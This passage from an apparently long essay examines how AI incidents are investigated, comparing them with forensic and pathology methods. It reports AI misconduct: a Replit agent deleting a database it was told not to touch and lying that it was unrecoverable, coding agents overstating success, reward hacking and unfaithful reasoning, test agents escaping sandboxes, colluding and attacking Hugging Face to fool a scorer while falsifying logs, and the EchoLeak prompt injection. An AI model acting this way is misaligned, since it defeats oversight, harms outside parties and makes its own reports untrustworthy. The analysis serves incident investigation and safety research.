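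The hypothesis that best explains a run of coin tosses is easy to identify. If 681 of 1,000 tosses land heads and the candidate biases are ten percentage points apart, the best explanation is a 70% bias toward heads. Nobody has a comparable measure of how well a hypothesis explains an AI incident. The simulated agents could also correct an early mistake by tossing the coin again, but an investigator may never get another log.

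### Attractive explanations and likely ones

In his influential book on inference to the best explanation, Peter Lipton distinguished "lovely" explanations from likely ones. The loveliest explanation would, if true, give the most understanding. Lipton thought loveliness was a guide to likeliness, but the two can diverge. For example, adding detail to an explanation can make it lovelier but less likely.

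Suppose someone says that the kidney tool's developers were behind schedule, used billing codes because the finance department had them ready, and never asked a doctor. This story is more satisfying than "the label is a billing code", but it can't be more probable, because it requires that shorter claim to be true and adds three more. If each addition has a probability of 0.8 given what comes before it, the story is about half as probable as the shorter claim. Incident reports often include this kind of detail, and readers may take it as a sign that the investigators know what happened.

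People usually defend a detailed story by saying that the detail makes it easier to test. Dahlman and Mackor accept that some virtues of an explanation, such as precision, don't make it more probable, but say that these virtues can help people choose which explanations to pursue. The finance department's emails would show whether anyone asked for the codes. Until somebody reads them, the extra detail only shows what to check.

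Simplicity is no safer as a general guide. Dellsén quotes the biologist Francis Crick's warning that a preference for simple theories, though useful in physics, can be "a very dangerous implement in biology". Dellsén concludes that whether simple explanations tend to be true depends on the subject. If so, investigators need to know how AI systems usually fail before they can assume that a single-cause explanation is better.

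### Causes that nobody listed

Van Fraassen's best-known objection is that the best available explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot". If the true cause isn't on the list, even a perfect ranking puts a false one first. Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann, for example, each defended a mistaken theory of heredity before anyone had proposed the chromosome theory.

In the kidney case, an administrator might have raised the alert threshold on the weekend the feed changed. That would explain F2 as well as D does, but it is not on the list of explanations. Bayes' rule doesn't correct for the omission, because the calculation assumes that the probabilities of M, D and R add up to 1. If the investigators think there is a one in five chance that the cause is something else, D's probability falls from 0.87 to 0.70. They can't calculate that chance from the evidence, because they don't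 know how likely the facts would be under a cause that nobody has described.

Lipton replied that people who rank explanations reliably must have mostly true background beliefs. He argued that they reached those beliefs by the same kind of reasoning, so they must also be fairly good at thinking of true explanations. But a ranking can be sound relative to false beliefs. Geologists once preferred fixed continents to Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift partly because accepted geophysics ruled out movement as rapid as he proposed. They changed their minds after the geophysics changed. Similarly, engineers who are sure that their data pipeline can't drop a field will rank a data fault low.

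Other philosophers would accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough in absolute terms. Dellsén objects that scientists presumably thought their discarded theories were good enough too, and suggests looking at the explanation's history instead. Confidence should grow as evidence accumulates that rivals would struggle to explain, and as people repeatedly try and fail to find a better explanation. An investigation that closes after a week has little of that history. It can still support the weaker conclusion that D is the best working hypothesis so far, which is enough to decide what to test next.

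Language models may be especially exposed to this objection. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on medical cases. GPT-5.4, the strongest of them on this task, put the right diagnosis in its top three 98.7% of the time when ranking a list it was given, but only 63% of the time when it had to propose diagnoses itself. Strict matching of disease names may account for some of the drop, and the gap was less clear on their other tasks. Newer models may do better, but choosing well from a human's list does not show that a model can come up with the right explanations itself.

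### Fluent explanations from language models

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* reports an experiment on whether a model's explanations match what actually happens. Claude Opus 4.5 did two kinds of tuning, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round, the model read some measurements, stated what it thought was limiting performance, chose a change and saw the result. The experiment compared how often the changes helped with how often the measurements moved as the explanations implied.

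One task was to speed up ten small programs by changing how a compiler translated them for the processor. The model had only indirect measurements of what the processor was doing, such as how often it failed to find data in its fast memory (the cache). The other task was to adjust the training of a small image-recognition network, where the model had direct measurements of the error and its rate of change.

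| Task | Change helped | Explanation matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler tuning | 72% | 41% |
| Network training | 60% | 90% |

For one program, the model said that its change would reduce cache misses. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. In the training task, the model correctly traced instability to a switch of training method, but the error rose from 0.77 to 1.17 after the remedy it chose.

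The title suggests more about coherence than the experiment measured. The model had to answer in a fixed format that linked observation, hypothesis and action, and every answer was assumed to be coherent. The two tasks also differ in ways other than how much the model could see, and a measurement can move in the predicted direction by coincidence. In a side experiment on the compiler task, changes helped only 20% to 33% of the time, depending on how much history the model saw, which is hard to reconcile with the 72% figure. The gap between 41% and 90% is large enough that even considerable error would not erase it, but it comes from only two tasks.

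Still, the compiler result is a warning for AI incidents, where investigators often have only indirect signs of what a system did. A repair that works doesn't confirm the explanation that came with it. If a model attributes the failure to the laboratory feed, investigators should check a measurement that would change if that were true. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models produce plausible hypotheses but don't check them against reality unless they are connected to other systems. Agents that can query logs and run tests have such connections, but may not use them well.

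### Settling on one story

People who weigh evidence tend to build a story out of it. Dahlman and Mackor summarise a theory by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, in which jurors arrange evidence into causes, intentions, actions and consequences, and fill the gaps from their knowledge of similar events. A juror's confidence in the story depends partly on whether it is the only coherent one available, so a person who never constructs a second story will feel surer than the evidence warrants.

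Once people favour a story, they also start to reinterpret the evidence. Dahlman and Mackor call this coherence bias. People overrate some alternatives and underrate others until everything fits. Thagard's program ECHO did much the same in the kidney case, where the leading hypothesis supported F4, which was false.

In tests, AI agents that diagnose cloud computing faults have shown the same habit of settling early. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) describes a model that immediately blamed high memory use and never considered the network or the disk, despite relevant alerts. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), an agent fixed on an advertising service that was always noisy and never looked at the underlying infrastructure, where a storage component had failed. A version with an added check before the investigation and another before committing to an answer found the right component.

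Agents can also create the evidence that misleads them. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes how an agent can test a connection using the wrong port number and then count the resulting failure as a symptom of the original fault. The diagnosis would be coherent even though the agent's own mistake caused that failure.

For criminal cases, the psychologist Peter van Koppen advises constructing several scenarios, trying to refute each one, and looking for facts that one scenario explains and the others don't. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a software system that applies similar rules to faults in self-driving heavy vehicles. Several AI analysts work in separate sessions using different methods. Each must propose a cause that evidence could refute, list the predictions that follow from it, and either give evidence against it or say that it found none. The system treats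 agreement between analysts as corroboration, which is reasonable only to the extent that they don't share blind spots.

For the kidney alert, the best next step would be to restore the correct laboratory values for the missed patients and run the tool again. Suppose their scores would rise above the alert line with probability 0.9 if the feed alone was at fault (D), and 0.1 if the label alone was (M). Without F4, the odds of D against M were 1.8 to 1. If the scores rise, the odds become about 16 to 1 in favour of D. If they don't, the odds become about 5 to 1 in favour of M.

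## What evidence do police and pathologists have that AI investigators lack?

Police and pathologists usually have a physical object, such as a bullet or a block of tissue, that outlasts the event and can be examined again if someone distrusts the first examination. They also have custody rules, collections of known samples for comparison, and statistics on how often people die of each cause. An AI investigator may have none of these. Often the best evidence is a record that a company happened to keep, and that company may be the one under investigation.

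Both older fields make serious mistakes, but researchers have at least measured some of them.

### Traces, custody and comparison

A burglar leaves fingerprints whether or not anyone planned to collect them, but most evidence about an AI system exists only if somebody set up software to record it before the failure. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear. The working memory of the chips that run the model ranks first, because the next request may overwrite it. The context window ranks second. It is the full text the model received, including its instructions and any documents that software fetched for it, and it usually disappears with the request unless somebody logs it.

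Police record everyone who handles an exhibit, so that a court can judge whether somebody might have altered it. For a digital file, investigators can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. This works well for a model's weights, the numbers set by training, but less well for a document collection that staff update every day, because the investigator's copy may already differ from the one the model used. Outside investigators have a worse problem, since the company may have replaced the model after the failure. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the field still needs a verifiable way to link an answer to the exact model version and settings that produced it.

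The closest thing AI investigators have to a body is the model's weights. These are better than a body in one respect, because an investigator who has them can read every number exactly. But reading the numbers doesn't reveal a wrong objective the way an autopsy can reveal a blocked artery. Researchers have techniques for tracing behaviour to particular training examples, or for finding hidden triggers planted in a model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that in large models the results are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

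Pathologists can interpret what they see because earlier pathologists compared many bodies with the patients' histories. In the eighteenth century, Giovanni Morgagni described 640 autopsies and matched the findings to the patients' symptoms (van den Tweel and Wittekind, 2015, *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine*). AI investigators have no such collection. The causes in the AI Incident Database are mostly inferred from public reports, and its counts can't serve as base rates.

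### How often the older methods are wrong

An autopsy lets a hospital check a diagnosis. Van den Tweel and Wittekind describe a meta-analysis of 53 autopsy series, which estimated that between 8.4% and 24.4% of autopsies at an American hospital would reveal a major error, meaning a missed diagnosis involved in the main cause of death, and between 4.1% and 6.7% would reveal an error that probably affected the patient's outcome. The ranges are wide because doctors choose which cases to send. The low figures are for a hospital that autopsies everyone who dies there, and the high ones are for a hospital that autopsies only 5%, presumably including more of the puzzling cases.

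Diagnosis is no more accurate in intensive care, despite all the monitoring there. Across 31 studies covering 5,863 autopsies of intensive-care patients, 28% of the autopsies revealed at least one misdiagnosis, and 8% revealed one that could have led to the patient's death.

All these figures depend on the autopsy being correct. Pathologists make mistakes too, but van den Tweel and Wittekind know of no study that has measured how often. Pathologists are also getting less practice, since the share of hospital deaths followed by an autopsy fell from about 50% around 1960 to about 10%.

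Researchers have tested how accurately examiners match fingerprints. In the FBI's best-known study, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints, and the researchers knew which pairs matched. When examiners reached a conclusion about prints from different people, they wrongly declared a match about once in 600 times. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the rate could be as high as once in 300, according to *PCAST recommends more forensic science* (2016). Examiners missed true matches far more often, about 7.5% of the time. They were volunteers who knew they were in a study, so they may have been more careful than usual.

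PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) applied this standard more widely. PCAST, a council of scientists and engineers that advised the US president, examined whether anyone had used realistic tests to measure the accuracy of methods for comparing DNA, fingerprints, bite marks, firearm marks, footwear and hair. The study took a year and included a review of more than 2,000 papers, according to the White House (2016). Fingerprint comparison met the standard, but PCAST warned that its error rate was probably higher than jurors expected, and that in another laboratory's study it could have been as high as 1 in 18. According to NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, PCAST advised judges not to admit comparisons of bite marks, firearm marks, footwear or hair.

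Hair comparison had the most serious problems. For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs under a microscope and told juries how likely it was that they came from the same person. In 2015 the FBI announced the first results of a review of that testimony. Examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in 257 of the 268 trials where their testimony helped the prosecution. An examiner can overstate the evidence for a correct match, so the review doesn't show how many matches were wrong. But in an earlier study that PCAST discusses, the FBI used DNA to recheck 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had been unable to tell apart, and 9 pairs came from different people.

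These examiners had physical samples, custody records and the trust of the courts, but nobody found the problem until somebody checked their work against a better method.

### How strong evidence changes confidence

Suppose investigators think a bad label and a bad data feed are equally likely to have caused a failure. If they then find a fact that is three times as likely with a bad label as with a bad feed, the probability of a bad label rises to 75%. If the fact is a thousand times as likely, it rises to 99.9%.

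Strong evidence also makes it matter less what the investigators believed at the start:

| Starting probability | After evidence 3 times likelier | After evidence 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 75% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 92% | 99.98% |

After the weak evidence, an investigator who started at 20% still thinks the bad label is probably not the cause, while one who started at 80% is nearly sure it is. After the strong evidence, the two almost completely agree.

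Weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case if they are independent. Seven such pieces, each three times as likely under one cause as under another, are together about 2,200 times as likely under the first. But AI investigators can seldom count on independence, because their evidence often all comes from one logging system.

A method's error rate limits how strong its evidence can be. If examiners wrongly declare a match in 1 of every 600 comparisons of prints from different people, a declared match is at most 600 times likelier when the prints come from the same person, however distinctive the pattern is. If the other evidence makes it 50% likely that the suspect left the print, a match raises that probability to at most 99.8%. But if the police have no other evidence and found the suspect by searching a database of 10,000 people, one of whom left the print, the probability after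 a match is at most about 6%.

Logs have the same kind of limit. Suppose a log shows blank readings 5% of the time when the feed was sound. Blank readings are then at most 20 times as likely with a bad feed as with a sound one, so they can raise the probability of a bad feed from 50% to about 95% at most. Investigators who don't know how often a log is wrong can't calculate this limit.

### What an AI investigator may have

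How much an investigator can find out depends mainly on access, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide into three levels. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the training records, and usually only the developer has it. A company that uses somebody else's model typically has grey-box access, which covers the prompts, logs and other deployment records but not the inside of the model. An outside regulator often starts with black-box access, which covers only the system's inputs and outputs. Real cases can fall between these levels, for example when an investigator has the logs but not the system prompt.

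Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, link each kind of record to the causes it can help to test. Applied to misspecification, data faults and misreporting, their approach gives roughly this picture:

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How it disappears | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | The developer replaces or retires the model | A wrong objective from training, if the same model behaves properly once its inputs are correct |
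| Prompts and context window | Developer or deploying company; users may keep their own messages | Nobody logs them | Wrong instructions, or bad inputs in use |
| Activity logs | Developer or deploying company | Logging was off, or the company deletes old logs | Misreporting |
| Tool records | Deploying company, tool supplier or user | The tool's contents change, as when somebody empties a shopping cart | Misreporting of what an agent did, or bad data from the tool |
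| Training data | Developer | Rarely lost, but rarely shared | A data fault in training |
| Version history | Developer | Nobody records an update | A fault that came in with a recent change, if nothing had changed |

Each entry in the last column depends on the record being complete and accurate. That is a large assumption for an agent's logs, because the agent may be able to falsify some of them.

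Investigators sometimes need only one relevant record to test an explanation. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its developer, xAI, blamed a change to the system prompt. Anyone with the model and both versions of the prompt could test that explanation in minutes. If the behaviour stopped under the old prompt, training alone could not have been the cause.

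Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. The companies have good privacy reasons for these policies, but a user who discovers a harm after two months may find that the log is gone. Laws requiring companies to keep records would help mainly with logs.

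The longest-lasting evidence, the model's weights and training data, can survive for years and may be the best guide to a fault that arose in training, but the people who first notice the harm usually can't get it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the logs and finds that a suspicious document in the assistant's collection doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself. The developer traces the behaviour to tampered training examples. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved harmfully but can't tell whether the model or its inputs were responsible, and by then the developer has updated the model.

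The paper grades the developer's finding as high confidence, the firm's as medium and the regulator's as low. The order is sensible, but nobody has measured how often findings at each grade are correct. The high grade also depends on a technique that the paper describes as approximate. The developer has the best evidence, but some findings would harm it more than they would harm the firm or the regulator.

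### The Tesla crash data

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which can steer the car and control its speed. He dropped a phone and bent down to get it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

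Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of video and sensor data, then marked its own copy for deletion. Two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician said the data were corrupted. When Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla and asked for the snapshot, the company searched its indexes, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

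But the police still had the computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that in October a hacker known as greentheonly searched a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory and found the key data within minutes. The copy also contained confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

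The evidence survived because police had kept the physical Autopilot computer for five years. Its survival was also partly luck, because switching it on starts automatic processes that can put stored data at risk. The technician had sworn that the computer stayed off during the 2019 visit, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it.

Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) presents all this as a deliberate cover-up. The judge, who had seen the evidence about the search, was not persuaded. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) attributes the problem to a "negligent failure" to find the data and orders Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. The motive makes little difference to anyone trying to find the cause of the crash, because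 they would have lacked the same evidence whether the search was sincere or dishonest.

The snapshot gave the plaintiffs something close to grey-box access. A video made from it shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, then planning a path through the parked truck. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) adds that the car had detected a stop sign and the edge of the road, but gave no audible warning and never used its emergency brakes.

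This rules out the simplest data fault, that the car's sensors missed the obstacles altogether, but it does not explain why the car failed to brake. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, and the two sides disagreed about whether that had disabled automatic emergency braking.

The plaintiffs mainly criticized the system's design. Tesla's manual said automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on roads like this one. Electrek, which quotes the trial transcripts, reports that map data in the recovered computer marked the area as restricted for automatic steering. If so, the car had the data it needed to block automatic steering there, which makes misspecification more plausible than missing data.

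Tesla welcomed the recovered data too. Its lawyer told the jury the data were "amazingly helpful" because they showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. McGee had already admitted looking down, and accepted that the junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed. The two sides' readings are compatible, since either an attentive driver or a more restrictive system might have prevented the crash. But no recording from the car could show whether McGee would have reached for the phone in a car without Autopilot. One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that any opinion on this would be speculative.

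In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable, and its share of the damages was $243 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists an appeal as pending, with a brief filed in July.

It isn't clear how much the dispute over the data affected the jury. Someone familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably had a significant impact. Two experts interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) instead emphasised Tesla's marketing, its weak monitoring of drivers and its failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. The 33% is a share of legal responsibility, so an engineer can't treat it as the probability that Autopilot caused the crash.

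Greentheonly says Tesla has since restricted access so much that data from a similar crash would be impossible to extract today.

### When the evidence cannot decide

Without records, investigators may be unable to rule out explanations that call for different repairs. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential information. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability, called EchoLeak, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public evidence fits at least two explanations. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might help with the first problem but would not be enough to fix the second. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts,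 the model's written reasoning, and records of what Microsoft changed.

Conclusions then depend heavily on what people already believed. A security specialist tends to suspect an attack, and a data engineer a broken feed. Published checklists can also favour one kind of cause. Most of the causes Dehghantanha and Homayoun list are forms of attack or tampering, such as poisoned training data and planted instructions. A model that does harm without any attack falls under a single "null hypothesis", which would have to cover the health-cost algorithm and most other cases of misspecification. The list omits false reports. An investigator who followed it closely could search thoroughly for an attack without ever checking whether the developers had chosen the wrong label.

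Courts may be the first to notice that AI investigations lack known error rates. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, list the questions that American judges have used since 1993 to assess expert methods: whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has a known error rate, whether experts have reviewed it in print, and whether the field accepts it. Some individual techniques for examining models could do well on several of these. But an investigation of a real incident combines many techniques with a good deal of judgement, and nobody knows the error rate of the whole process. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that their own workflow has not yet been evaluated across a set of real investigations. Until such evaluations exist, readers of an AI incident report cannot tell whether "high confidence" means 75% or 99.9%.

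### Running the system again

AI investigators do have one advantage over pathologists, because they can copy a model and run it again. A pathologist can't bring the patient back and try a different drug. A developer that still has the weights can rerun the model with one input changed and the rest kept the same, and see whether the failure stops. Several teams can do this at once on identical copies, whereas a laboratory can use up a small blood sample in testing.

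Repeated runs can also provide some of the numbers used in Bayes' rule. Suppose the financial assistant recommends the fraudulent product in 60 of 200 runs with the suspicious document in its collection and in 2 of 200 without it. The recommendation is then about 30 times as likely when the document is present. A detective can rarely measure this likelihood ratio so directly for a single case.

But the copy has to match the original. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list what can change the result, including the model version, the settings, the random numbers used to choose each word, the documents available and the state of any tools. A regulator with only black-box access may be testing a newer model that no longer fails. If the old model is gone, a test that the newer one passes is almost no evidence of what happened.

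## Can an AI system's own account of its failure be trusted?

Investigators can also ask an AI system what happened, and it will nearly always answer. The answer's reliability depends on which record it comes from. AI agents give three kinds of account, and people often treat them as the same.

The action log lists the commands an agent ran and the results it got back. It is reliable if a separate program writes it, the agent can't change it and nothing is missing. The chain of thought, which the model writes as it works, is a good guide to why the model acted if it needed those steps to reach its decision and nobody trained it to make its reasoning look acceptable.

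The third kind is an answer the model gives when someone questions it afterwards. Such an answer can reliably explain why something happened only if the model has some access to the process that produced its earlier behaviour. Often it has only the transcript, or the part still in its context window. It is then like the security contractor in the Robert Williams case, who identified a thief from a video without having seen the theft.

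### The deleted database

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company whose tools write software from plain-language requests, deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. AI Investigations, a website for people who investigate AI incidents, reports that the agent also fabricated records and claimed that nobody could restore the database. The claim was false, and Lemkin got the data back.

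The agent wrote in its explanation that it had "panicked", which is very little evidence about the cause. The instruction to change nothing may have dropped out of the text the model was still reading, or training may have rewarded it more for finishing tasks than for obeying limits. A model that learned from human writing might well apologize for panicking in either case. Suppose the two causes start out equally likely, and 30% of agents would write "panicked" if the first were true and 25% if the second were. The word would then raise the probability of the first cause from 50% to only about 55%.

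The agent's claim that it panicked also doesn't identify anything engineers could fix. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This separation would have protected Lemkin's data whatever led the agent to delete it, so its absence is a better candidate for the root cause than anything the agent wrote.

AI Investigations advises against asking an agent for its reasons in the first hours after an incident, and calls the agent's statements "artifacts, not testimony". It also recommends reporting a model's behavior as a rate. If investigators put the same question to 50 fresh copies and get several incompatible motives, most of those motives must be wrong. Agreement would be less informative, because the copies share the same training and may give the same stock excuse.

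False accounts also occur in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The rate is probably higher among sessions that people investigate, since they seldom investigate one that went well.

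### Does the chain of thought show what drove an answer?

Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a note that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length before answering. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, so both left out the likely cause in most cases. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the figure as less than 20%, which is somewhat lower than these published averages. In a related test of cheating, the models were trained on tasks with a loophole that earned reward. They then used the loophole almost every time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned it less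 than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a more encouraging comparison, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, though the comparison tested only hints that invited the model to agree with someone. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from "monitorability", because a chain of thought can look faithful and still leave out a factor that a monitor needs to see.

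How far a model's written reasoning can be trusted seems to depend largely on whether the model needs to write it to reach its answer. A model can follow a simple hint, such as a note about an expert's opinion, without working through it in writing. In 2025, Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints too complicated for that, and the models' use of them nearly always showed in the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into a chain of thought and checks whether the rest of the text follows them. If the model ignores the error and still gets the right answer, the written steps were not controlling the result. The paper finds that the difficulty of the task affects how much control they have, so a chain of thought from a long, hard job should be better evidence than one from a quiz question.

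Investigators can also test a particular chain of thought. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor given as decisive and running the model again. For example, if a bank's assistant gives the applicant's income as the reason for refusing a loan, investigators can raise the income and leave everything else the same. If the assistant still refuses, income wasn't decisive. If it approves the loan, income mattered, but the applicant's postcode may also have mattered without appearing in the reasoning.

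*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal calculations, rather than the model's own explanation, to find where its reasoning becomes unfaithful. The method turns the calculations behind each written word into a readable description and trains a classifier on those descriptions. It requires access to the model's internals.

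### Can models report their own internal states?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this by planting a state inside the model instead of a hint in the question. Lindsey recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, added it to the model during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It hardly ever reported an injected thought when there was none.

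Some self-reports do depend on what is happening inside the model, but a report that it has noticed something is much more informative than a report that it hasn't. If the false alarm rate is 1%, a "yes" is 20 times as likely with an injected thought as without one, while a "no" is about 0.8 times as likely and barely changes the odds. The test was also artificial, and the model had been told what to look for, so the results don't show that a model can report why it deleted a database an hour ago.

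Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's explanation with its actual method. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it got the answer, the model said it had carried the one. That is how people usually explain such a sum, just as they might explain a disaster by saying they "panicked".

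### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test computers and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular security flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

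*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report.

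Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents didn't need to steal the answers, because within hours of finding each other they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. The scorer OpenAI used made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. The agents were wrong about the scorer, but their reasoning may still be good evidence of what they were trying to do.

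The evidence for this motive comes largely from chains of thought. An AI model tagged the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| | Agents |
|---|---|
| Any interest in the scorer | 97 |
| Any interest in solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Scorer as the main motive | about 60 |
| Solutions or records of other runs as the main motive | about 30 |

The first two rows hardly separate the motives, so the conclusion depends on the last two. The investigators had no time to check the tags carefully, and they warn that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. So their report says that the attack "seemed" to be mainly about the scorer. In a statement to Fortune, METR and Redwood called the scorer the main reason without qualification, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The report's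 more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

The model that did most of the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent's submission to Hugging Face was malicious and deceptive. They didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They therefore trust their understanding of this incident less than they would if it had been simple enough for people to investigate by hand.

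### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified records of what the agent had run or what its tools had returned. The agents were developing a way to deceive a scorer they imagined. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, and they found no agent that had used a falsified record to conceal something larger.

The figure is a minimum, because the search missed some falsifications that the investigators already knew about. An earlier search for deception had missed this kind of tampering entirely. A sufficiently skilful falsification might also leave no trace in the transcript. Wijk and colleagues argue that if such falsifications were happening, they would expect to see some attempts of intermediate skill, which is reasonable but not conclusive.

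An action log is normally the most reliable of the three kinds of testimony. In this case, the chain of thought was in one way more reliable, because agents wrote openly in it about wanting to tamper with their records. The investigators also searched for agents planning to disguise their reasoning and found none. This may change if future agents expect someone to read their reasoning and penalise them for it, because they would then have the same motive to falsify it that these agents had to falsify the log.

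### OpenAI's version

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, and the two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Its shorter companion piece, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), repeats this but also acknowledges that most agents already had the correct flag and kept going because they thought it wasn't enough, which supports Wijk and colleagues' account. The motive affects the choice of fix, since restricting access to the solutions would do little to stop agents that could already generate the flags.

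The reports also seem to conflict about the logs. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false records in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if graders and monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI had not observed the same cases, but neither report settles this. Until OpenAI explains which log it meant, its assurance should carry little weight against 96 documented examples.

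OpenAI also investigated why its models cheated, which was outside the other team's scope. It reviewed past training and found that one model had broken into the place where a reference answer was stored, copied the answer and received a reward. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer system became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. This is evidence of misspecification, because training rewarded results the model had obtained in ways nobody wanted.

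Faulty tasks contributed too. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of the tasks are impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This is better evidence than any stated motive because it depends on which tasks the agents discussed, not on how they explained themselves. It doesn't prove that they cheated only because the tasks were impossible, since the unsolved tasks also gave them more time to stray from the work. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

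### Using an account as a lead

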